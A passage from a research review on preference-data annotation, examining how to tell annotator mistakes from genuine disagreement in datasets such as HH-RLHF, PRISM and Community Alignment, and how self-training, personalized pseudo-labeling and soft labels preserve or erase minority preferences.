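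*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of error using the same data. Its statistical framework attributes disagreement to item difficulty, each annotator's consistent habits, momentary slips and different interpretations. The table shows how much the log-odds of an error varied between items and between annotators, and the effect of ambiguity.

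| | Label departs from the consensus | Author later rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between items (standard deviation) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Spread between annotators (standard deviation) | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Odds of an error on ambiguous items, relative to others | 9.05 | 0.68 |

Dissent from the consensus was concentrated on particular items, while withdrawn labels came disproportionately from particular annotators. Ambiguity made dissent far more likely but withdrawal somewhat less likely. The 9.05 figure for dissent is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. Four annotators are also too few to measure individual differences precisely. Still, dissent looks like a poor guide to whether a label is a mistake, and a weak annotator trained on pooled labels has little other information for identifying mistakes.

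Some of the surviving disagreement reflects personal leanings. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that one of the four annotators chose "neither" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. Either leaning could come from a considered standard or from misunderstanding the categories, so the explanations matter.

Software has not yet been shown to do this review as well as people. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found in 2024 that standard error-detection methods, including ones that flag labels that are hard for a model to learn, were much worse than people at finding the errors. GPT-4 was the best system they tested but still fell short of people. Today's models are far more capable and might do better.

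### What divides people in preference data

Preference datasets rarely include annotators' reasons, so researchers have to infer them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people rate each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. They had restored the pairs with high disagreement that the original HelpSteer2 release left out.

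They then identified likely causes in samples of contested pairs. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
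| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it has no category for annotator error. "Mistakes in a response" refers to the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text, and because almost any two responses differ in length or formatting, they could find a plausible reason for a disagreement even if the dissenter had misclicked.

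How strongly annotators prefer a response is better evidence. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Those annotators were probably not indifferent, although people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

Reward models had trouble telling contested pairs from settled ones. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two scores could identify strongly contested pairs. Bradley–Terry models had a ROC AUC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and training on every individual label instead of the majority choice didn't help.

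This is a problem for confidence weighting, because the weak annotator is a small Bradley–Terry reward model. If it behaves like these larger ones, it will give many contested pairs as much weight as settled ones, and the weighting will do little to protect minority preferences. Nobody has tested the weak annotators this way. Models designed to predict how much ratings vary scored between 0.55 and 0.65, which is better but still unreliable.

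Language-model judges also picked winners where people were divided. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.8% of contested pairs, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which people agreed. It picked a winner for only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators had called equal, so it could call ties, but it didn't call them more often when people disagreed.

The judges' scores also showed a bias against clarifying questions. When a request was unclear, responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, while responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48. The gold reward models in the self-training studies also gave clarifying questions low scores in several printed examples, so this bias may be common among automated judges.

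### Reducing mistakes without creating agreement

Better working conditions can prevent some annotator mistakes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot study to find out why people disagree. Researchers should treat the remaining disagreement as information only after taking these steps.

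How much disagreement should remain depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll expect almost none when annotators count words, some when they identify what a blurry image shows, and a good deal when they judge whether a remark is sexist, because that draws on their own beliefs and experience. Labeling a preference pair can involve all three kinds of judgment. Someone comparing two summaries might check the word limit, interpret the source and judge the tone, so classifying the task isn't enough to tell whether a particular label is a mistake.

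Stricter instructions can also produce agreement that means little. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers defined television violence so precisely that annotators agreed well, but the definition put the home-video comedy *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

Suggestions from a model can have a similar effect. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 people to mark events in surveillance-style videos and label them as normal or abnormal. Each person labeled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggestions, which they could change or delete.

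| | From scratch | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pairs of annotators | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spread in when events start | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread in when events end | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Suggestions mainly helped people agree on when an event started and ended, and had less effect on what they thought it was. People accepted only 24% of the suggestions unchanged and gave half of them a different label, which is some evidence that reviewers don't simply confirm whatever a model proposes.

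Nobody deleted a suggestion outright, and the assisted annotations matched the suggesting model's grouping of images more closely than unassisted ones did. Gutiérrez and colleagues say the study was too small to rule out subtle losses of minority interpretations. The model's influence could be stronger with preference labels than with video segments, because a reviewer can only accept or reject the suggested winner and has less room to correct it partially.

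### What a dataset has to record

Separating mistakes from differing judgments requires information that most preference datasets don't contain. Plank recommends keeping annotator IDs, completion times and written reasons.

| Record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| An anonymous ID for each annotator, with several people labeling each pair | A steady personal standard from isolated dissent |
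| Repeat labels from the same person, with the responses in reverse order | Stable answers from slips and position habits |
| Strength of preference, with a "no preference" option | Disagreement from indifference |
| A written reason and the author's later verdict on it | A considered judgment from a misreading |
| The exact instructions and the time spent | Dissent from following a different instruction or rushing |
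| Any model suggestion and the changes made to it | Independent agreement from agreement with a model |

The cheapest addition is to have annotators label some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. For a dataset of 160,000 labels, 5% would mean 8,000 extra labels, enough to estimate how often annotators overall give the same label again to within about 1 percentage point.

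The same number of repeats would reveal much less about any one person. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate is 68% could easily score from 48% to 88%. Repeats can therefore show roughly how much of the disagreement is unstable, but not which labels are mistakes. Researchers would need to return to the annotators to identify those, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. A study of self-training could limit this review to a random sample of the labels that the weak annotator overruled, plus some that it kept, for comparison.

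## Who the annotators are and how much it matters

One explanation of self-training's advantage over human labels assumes that annotators made careless mistakes, and the other assumes that some of them wanted something different from the majority. Much of the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators, though a small group of American crowdworkers labeled most of it. Some newer datasets record who gave each label and show real average differences between groups of annotators, but in the best-documented case these differences account for only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

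### The people behind HH-RLHF

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and some freelancers from Upwork. Workers chatted with a model and compared two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful one. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers picked "select" workers from this group, mainly for the variety and sophistication of their conversations. These workers and the Upwork freelancers eventually numbered about 30.

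If 20 people supplied 80% of the labels, each supplied 4% on average. Two or three people with unusual tastes or bad labeling habits could therefore have shaped about a tenth of the dataset.

An anonymous survey covered the select workers and a larger group of general workers, who mostly did harmlessness tasks.

| | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
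| White | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 9% | 4% |
| Asian | 3% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 4% |
| Aged 55 or over | 16% | 0% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

The select group included one Black and one Hispanic worker. The published results don't cover politics or religion, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can link workers' answers to their labels. A group this small can also miss a view by chance. If 10% of Americans hold some view, 20 people drawn at random would include nobody who holds it about 12% of the time.

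Indifference is probably less of a problem in HH-RLHF than you might expect from a scale with no midpoint. The instructions told workers to press a button near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference. Some arbitrary choices still got through, such as one between two responses that both read "You're welcome."

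Anthropic's instructions also addressed some of the disputed preferences. In an expanded guide, which workers could open from the task page, Anthropic explained that someone describing a difficult personal situation may need empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer. In the grief example, workers following this advice could account for part of a 70% majority for the gentle response. The guide added that the assistant "should only ask for more information if it's relevant". The annotator who preferred a clarifying question to a list of vegetables may have applied that rule and found the question relevant. If so, the weak annotator overruled a judgment Anthropic had asked workers to make.

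Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor. Afzali and colleagues' weak annotator matched the workers' labels about as often, though on a different sample of pairs. This is further evidence that the annotator's small size isn't the main reason it contradicts so many labels.

Some of the workers' choices were clearly mistakes. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links, although the guide warned that the model made links up. Because many workers shared this error, self-training would probably preserve it.

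Agreement was a poor way to find bad annotators. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because choosing between responses was harder. A latent-truth model that gives each person a single reliability score could easily have rated these workers as unreliable.

### Hiring for agreement

Other developers screened annotators for agreement before labeling began. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). According to *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), the criteria included agreement on rankings and on which speech was sensitive. OpenAI wanted people who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups",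 but people outside those groups could meet that criterion. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a stricter test that required annotators to match the research team's answer keys at least 90% of the time. The team did not aim for complete agreement, partly because that could introduce more of its own biases.

This kind of screening makes sense when the test items have right answers. If they include matters of taste, it can exclude annotators with a minority preference before labeling begins. Suppose a developer's test consisted of pairs like the grief example, with an answer key that always favored the gentle response. Almost everyone who firmly prefers bluntness would fail, and the dataset would look nearly unanimous. Self-training on it would overrule few annotators, but only because the developer had already excluded most of those who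 would have disagreed.

### Datasets that identify their annotators

PRISM (2024) and Community Alignment (2025) are preference datasets built to study how people differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares them with HH-RLHF.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | Uncertain | 1,500 | 3,603 |
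| Separate record for each annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 people in the US and UK | 2,215 people in five countries |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The original comparison lists 115 annotators for HH-RLHF, but that is the number of general workers who answered the survey, so the true total is probably higher.

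PRISM's annotators wrote their own prompts, mostly on topics where people's values differ, and compared responses from 21 models. The dataset is good evidence of what different people ask for and like. But because each prompt has only one annotator, it can't show how a population would split on a particular pair of responses.

DICES (2023) keeps the individual ratings that several people gave each conversation, so it can show how their opinions differ. However, the ratings concern safety rather than general preferences.

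Community Alignment has many labels from each annotator and many annotators for each prompt. Its annotators came from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators label the same prompts, although MultiPref already had four labels per pair. Ten labels give a better estimate of opinion than four, but the estimate is still rough. If 30% of people held a minority view, they would supply between one and five of the ten labels about 92% of the time.

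Models trained on these datasets may also learn different habits. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that when two responses differed in how much they validated what the user had said, people chose the more validating one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and 52% in Community Alignment. The rate was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on responses.

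The gap was wider for moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader marked as invalid. In Chatbot Arena, annotators preferred the more validating response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less validating one. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A more representative pool of annotators could explain this, but so could differences in the prompts, the instructions or how the responses were generated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that the measured preference depends on all of these.

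### Five countries and 21 language models

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four responses to each. Three of the responses differed along a dimension of values, with one at each end and one in between. The fourth was a model's default response.

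The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. Each choice scored 0 at one end of a dimension, 1 at the other, and 0.5 in the middle, and a person's position was the average of their scores.

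The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and GPT-4o placed the models' responses on the same dimensions. People's positions varied widely in every country. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter, and only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each participant made only about seven choices on each dimension, assuming the prompts were evenly divided between the two. If participants had picked at random among the three curated responses, their average scores would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. They would form a single peak in the middle with some people in every quarter, which is roughly the pattern the study describes. The models' scores average about three times as many prompts, which also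 makes the models look more alike. So the survey probably overstates how much people's stable preferences vary. But noise can't explain why nearly all the models ended up in the same quarter.

The lack of variety among models limits what annotators can express. Four responses from one model included at least one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one reflecting survival values 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

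They also tested whether the choice of candidate responses affects what a model can learn. GPT-4o labeled PRISM prompts by choosing the response that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses barely changed, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on more varied responses beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time.

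The human-labeled baseline is therefore an incomplete standard for judging what self-training erases. The response pairs in HH-RLHF came mostly from versions of one Anthropic model. If neither response in a pair reflected what an annotator wanted, the label could not record that preference, so the baseline would lack it.

On these everyday requests, preferences varied a great deal within each country but not significantly between countries, so where someone lived did little to predict which responses they would choose.

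### How groups differ in their ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany and trained models on the ratings of different groups. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings in total. The prompts all related to gender. The responses came from an uncensored model that was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

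The table lists the statistically significant differences. The 18% in the first is a change in odds, though published summaries describe it as men rating responses "18% less toxic". The last column is easier to interpret. It gives the share of the group that would agree with a description if half of the comparison group did.

| Group and comparison | Description of the response | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, against 50% |
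|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
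| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Country made no significant difference to ratings of any of the five qualities. The researchers tested 70 coefficients, so three or four would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The results for Black participants' sensitivity ratings, men's bias ratings and older people's helpfulness ratings are strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. The gender difference in toxicity ratings, with a p-value of 0.002, is less secure after allowing for so many tests.

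Groups may give different ratings because they hold different values or, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, because they read a word such as "helpful" differently. Black participants' ratings of toxicity and bias were almost the same as White participants', so they weren't simply more inclined to agree with every statement. But they may have understood "sensitive" and "emotionally aware" differently, and the ratings alone can't rule that out.

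### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from each pair of groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

| Training data compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
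| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The last two results run in the opposite direction to the survey. Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be because a stricter group draws clearer distinctions between good and bad responses, or because GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness are closer to those of liberal and White participants. Black participants might have judged the model trained on their own ratings to be more emotionally aware, but they didn't rate the final models.

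Repeating the experiment with seven models shows how much the effect depends on the model, but not how much it would change with different annotators, because all seven learned from the same people in each group. Comparing models trained on two random halves of a single group would have shown how large a difference to expect by chance.

### Keeping, averaging or outvoting the ratings

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. About three people had rated each of 1,761 responses, and the raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the responses. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to the models before fine-tuning. The label count for consensus is an estimate based on the rate of disagreement.

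| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also provides three times as many labels. The weak result for unanimous responses is even harder to interpret, because that method had only about 5% as many labels as keeping every rating. Afzali and colleagues got better results by training on only the most confident 30% of pairs, but they started with a far larger dataset. The researchers don't report how many training pairs each of their methods produced, so the effect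 of dataset size remains uncertain.

Averaging is the most informative comparison because it leaves one label per response, like majority voting, yet still achieves 95% of the reduction from keeping every rating. So the number of labels can't be the main reason majority voting did worse, and a model can get most of the benefit without training on the separate ratings.

Majority voting was hardly better than using a single person's rating, probably because it is a crude way to combine three ratings on a five-point scale. If three people choose "strongly disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree" when asked whether a response is toxic, there is no majority, and the method picks one of the three at random. Averaging gives "neutral", which at least reflects all three. With only two raters, any disagreement is a tie.

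A separate test also suggests that the strength of people's ratings matters. Keeping all the ratings but reducing the five-point scale to a binary choice weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198. HH-RLHF lost the same kind of information when Bai and colleagues treated all the remaining preferences as equally strong.

The outcome was a toxicity score from one AI judge. A model can score as less toxic while ignoring the people who disagreed, so none of this shows that keeping ratings protects a minority. The experiment does support the predictive argument for keeping more detail in the labels, but that detail can survive even when researchers average everyone's ratings.

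### Disagreement within groups

People in the same group often disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Group | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| Liberals | 0.39 |
| Conservatives | 0.33 |
| White participants | 0.35 |
| Black participants | 0.44 |

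If differences between groups caused most of the disagreement, agreement within groups would be high. Low agreement could come from different standards or from carelessness, even after the researchers removed about a quarter of the recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving suspiciously uniform answers.

The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much demographic traits explain. In the type of model the study used, the variation that remains after accounting for the predictors has a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$. The coefficient for men's toxicity ratings is −0.197. With nearly equal numbers of men and women, gender contributes a variance of

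$$0.25 \times 0.197^2 \approx 0.01,$$

or 0.3% of the total. The same calculation for all the demographic traits together gives about 0.6% for toxicity and 1% for emotional awareness. It treats the traits as unrelated to one another, but it also leaves out the variation between participants and between prompts, which would make the shares smaller.

A trait that explains 1% of the variation in ratings can still affect a trained model. Individual differences partly cancel out over hundreds of ratings, while a small average difference between groups remains. So the choice of annotators can change a model's behavior even though a person's demographics are a poor guide to their ratings.

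Demographics were somewhat more useful in Fleisig and colleagues' study of offensive texts, where raters' backgrounds helped a model predict individual ratings, though no more than their survey answers did.

### Can a group's average stand in for a minority view?

The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals think from the average of their group. For example, if 50% of women and 45% of men rate a response as toxic, someone who guesses "not toxic" for everyone is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each person's gender doesn't improve on that, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for men, and either guess is right half the time for women.

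For a yes-or-no preference, the share of the variation that groups explain is

$$\frac{\sum_g w_g (v_g - v)^2}{v(1-v)},$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $v_g$ is the proportion of the group that holds the view, and $v$ is the proportion of everyone who holds it.

In the grief example, suppose half the people are men and half are women, and 33% of the men and 27% of the women prefer the blunt response. Gender then explains 0.4% of the variation. A developer who trained one weak annotator on men's labels and another on women's would gain nothing, because most people in both groups prefer the gentle response. Both annotators would mark it as better every time, and the labels would still not reflect the preference of the 30 people who want bluntness.

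Group averages work better when a view is concentrated in one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 people belong to a group in which 16 prefer bluntness, while only 14 of the other 80 do. Group membership then explains about 30% of the variation. A separate weak annotator for the group would preserve the choices of those 16 people, but it would overrule the four members who prefer gentleness, and the 14 people outside the group who prefer bluntness would still be outvoted.

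Hate speech aimed at a particular group may be closer to this second case, since its targets may judge it differently from everyone else. The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected look much more like the first case. For preferences like these, a group's average represents minority views poorly, because most of the people who hold them are probably spread across every group and outvoted in each.

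## Self-training and aggregation methods that keep disagreement

Self-training overwrites a minority view when one model learns from everyone's labels and then picks a single winner for each pair. Instead, a labeling model can learn the preferences of each person or of one population, and a label can record a vote share rather than a winner. Researchers have tried all three approaches, though often with simulated users or only a few dozen real ones.

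### A separate set of pseudo-labels for each person

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) generated separate pseudo-labels for each user in *PerSPL* (Personalized Semi-supervised Preference Learning). The method starts with a few comparisons from each user and a large shared pool of unlabeled single responses. Its reward model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y,u)$ that also depends on the user $u$.

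To mark a single response as good or bad for a user, the method has to compare the response's score with scores on other prompts. Bradley–Terry training doesn't make those scores comparable, because it uses only the difference between the two scores in each pair. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but any cutoff between 1 and 100 would mark both responses to the first prompt as good and both responses to the second as bad.

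PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labeled pair toward zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{center}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2\right],$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. With perfect centering, both pairs in the example score 0.5 and −0.5, and a cutoff at zero sorts all four responses correctly. The full procedure has four steps.

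1. The reward model trains on the labeled comparisons with the centering penalty.
2. For each user, the method fits a calibration curve $f_u$, which converts a score into the probability that the user would choose the response. It fits the curve to the user's labeled responses, counting chosen ones as 1 and rejected ones as 0, and never lets the curve fall as the score rises.
3. The method scores responses from the shared pool for each user. If $f_u(r)$ is above a threshold, such as 0.8, the response gets the pseudo-label "good" for that user. If it is below 0.2, the response gets "bad". Otherwise it gets no label.
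4. The reward model starts again from scratch and trains on the original comparisons and the pseudo-labels together. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

In the example of the grieving user, the same gentle response could be "good" for 70 people and "bad" for the other 30. PerSPL also keeps every original comparison, so it never reverses anyone's choice.

A dozen comparisons are too few to fit a detailed model of a person. For the two benchmarks with real users, PerSPL learns only two shared scoring functions and describes each user by the weights on them. The weights add up to 1, so a single number places each user between the two functions. This makes it feasible to learn from so few labels, but the model still can't represent a preference that isn't a blend of the two functions.

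The table shows how often the reward model predicted real users' held-out choices. Reddit TLDR is the summary dataset from the earlier experiments, and Chatbot Arena contains votes on chatbot responses. The rival is the method with the best overall average on that benchmark. The margins come from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Users | Labeled pairs per user | PerSPL | Best rival | Margin (points) |
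|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TLDR | In training | 100 | 70.7% | 70.0% | 0.8 |
| Reddit TLDR | New | 50 | 70.1% | 69.8% | 0.4 |
| Reddit TLDR | In training | 150 | 70.9% | 70.0% | 0.9 |
| Reddit TLDR | New | 50 | 70.3% | 69.6% | 0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | In training | 25 | 83.0% | 81.3% | 1.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | New | 12 | 81.0% | 78.4% | 2.7 |

PerSPL also led on PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, but both use simulated users, whose labels contain no errors and whose preferences never change. A PersonalLLM "user" is a random mixture of ten reward models, and a HelpSteer2 "user" is a random set of weights on five qualities that people rated.

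The Chatbot Arena margins are larger but less reliable. The test covered 38 people and 571 comparisons, so an overall lead of 2.2 points is roughly a dozen extra correct predictions. The published confidence intervals exclude zero, but they reflect only five random splits of the same 38 people into training users and new users.

Personalizing a reward model doesn't guarantee better predictions. On Reddit, with 100 labels per training user, PerSPL averaged 70.4%, compared with 63.8% for an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's labels. Two other personalized methods averaged only about 57%, though both used much smaller language models. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL's lead over the ordinary model was smaller, 82.0% to 79.2%.

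The pseudo-labels themselves helped modestly. On Reddit, they raised accuracy by 1.3 and 1.8 points for training users and by 0.6 and 0 points for new ones. Without centering, they lowered accuracy for training users by about 6 points. Abstaining on uncertain responses made little difference, since labeling nearly every response lowered performance by only 0.2 points on HelpSteer2.

Xu, Wei and colleagues also reversed HelpSteer2 labels at random, and PerSPL's lead over the strongest competing method grew to 6.7 points when they reversed half. At that rate the labels contain no information about anyone's preferences, so the lead can't come from learning users' tastes better.

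### Extending the labels of one population

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026), Galatolo and Beloucif instead wanted to adapt a model to a population that can supply only a few hundred labels.

1. Members of the population label up to 500 pairs.
2. A language model processes each response, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token. They use three layers just past the middle of the model.
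3. A linear probe learns to tell chosen from rejected responses. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ and $b$ are learned.
4. The probe labels 50,000 more pairs, picking the response with the higher probability, and the model trains on those labels.

On HH-RLHF, the probes matched 58% to 62% of held-out human labels. Afzali and colleagues' weak annotator, trained on roughly a hundred times as many labels, matched about 64% on its own test pairs. Most of what a model can predict about these labels therefore seems to be a simple pattern that it can learn from a few hundred examples.

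Galatolo and Beloucif compared the resulting models with ones trained on all 50,000 original labels, across five models, three datasets and four training losses. An AI judge could declare ties, and many of the published figures add ties to wins. The table subtracts the ties and counts how many of the five models had more wins than losses with probe labels.

| Training loss | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
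|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KTO | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Probe labels beat the original labels in 9 of the 60 comparisons, and 8 of those wins came with IPO. The IPO wins are doubtful because in 6 of them the same probe-trained model lost to a model trained on random labels, so something other than label quality is deciding the outcome in those cases.

The human evaluation doesn't settle the matter. With IPO and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, people preferred the probe-trained model to the original-label one by 76% to 19%, whereas the AI judge had favored the original-label model by 45% to 34%. The human percentages fit a small sample of 21 or 42 comparisons, but a lead that wide is unlikely to be chance.

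Probe labels did better against smaller budgets. With DPO on HH-RLHF, they beat training directly on the same 500 labels for four of five models, and did the same against 1,000 labels. Against 2,500 labels, they lost for all five models. With DPO, extending 500 labels with a probe is therefore worth perhaps two to five times as many labels.

### Whether alignment hides minority preferences

Galatolo and Beloucif also used activations to examine whether an aligned model is suitable for labeling data for people outside the mainstream. They compared the average activations of chosen and rejected responses. On standard datasets, the two averages were up to 40% further apart after instruction and preference training than before. On PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries, the averages were clearly apart in the pre-trained model but much closer together, or indistinguishable, in the aligned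 version.

If this holds generally, an aligned model is a poor annotator for those people because training has weakened the model's internal distinction between what they like and what they reject. A weak annotator built from a pre-trained model would be safer. GPT-4o and similar models would also be less trustworthy as labelers and judges.

The evidence is thin, though, because the published illustration covers only Llama 3.2 1B and there are no figures for how much the separation shrank in other models. Distance between averages is also a loose measure of what a probe can detect. On the standard datasets, the distance grew by up to 40% while probe accuracy usually changed by less than 3 points, so a shorter distance on PRISM doesn't necessarily mean that the information is gone.

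In a related test, the aligned Qwen 3 14B was prompted to choose between responses. It matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar but only 47.2% in HH-RLHF, slightly worse than guessing. Probes on smaller models did better on HH-RLHF, so the labels there contain a pattern that the prompted model missed.

The next test applied the whole method to one PRISM group, Africans aged 18 to 24. A probe trained on 500 of the group's labels relabeled all of PRISM's roughly 27,000 pairs, replacing everyone else's choices with predictions of the group's. In six of eight settings, the final model's responses were more similar to the ones the group had preferred than those of a model trained on all the group's own labels. Similarity is a weak measure of preference, and nobody from the group judged the results.

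The experiment shows that relabeling can spread a minority's preferences as easily as a majority's. But the probe treats the group as having one preference, so its labels override the preferences of dissenters within it. Galatolo and Beloucif warn that the 500 labels may come mainly from a community's most accessible or vocal members.

### Recording a vote share instead of a winner

A soft label gives the proportion of people who prefer a response. If that proportion is $q$ and the model's score lead for the response is $g$, the loss is

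$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,q \log \sigma(g) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-g).$$

Training moves the lead at the rate $q - \sigma(g)$ and stops when $\sigma(g) = q$. In the grief example, it stops at 70%, the same point where training on individual human labels would stop on average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, likewise show that in classification, drawing one person's label at random in each pass through the data has the same expected loss as using soft labels.

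A weak annotator already estimates the probability $\sigma(d)$ that its choice is the better one, but confidence weighting uses that probability only to weight each pair. This suggests a small change to self-training, which is to use the probability as the soft label. That would keep the 70% instead of pushing the model toward unanimity. Kim and colleagues did something similar, but only for the least confident 10% of pairs.

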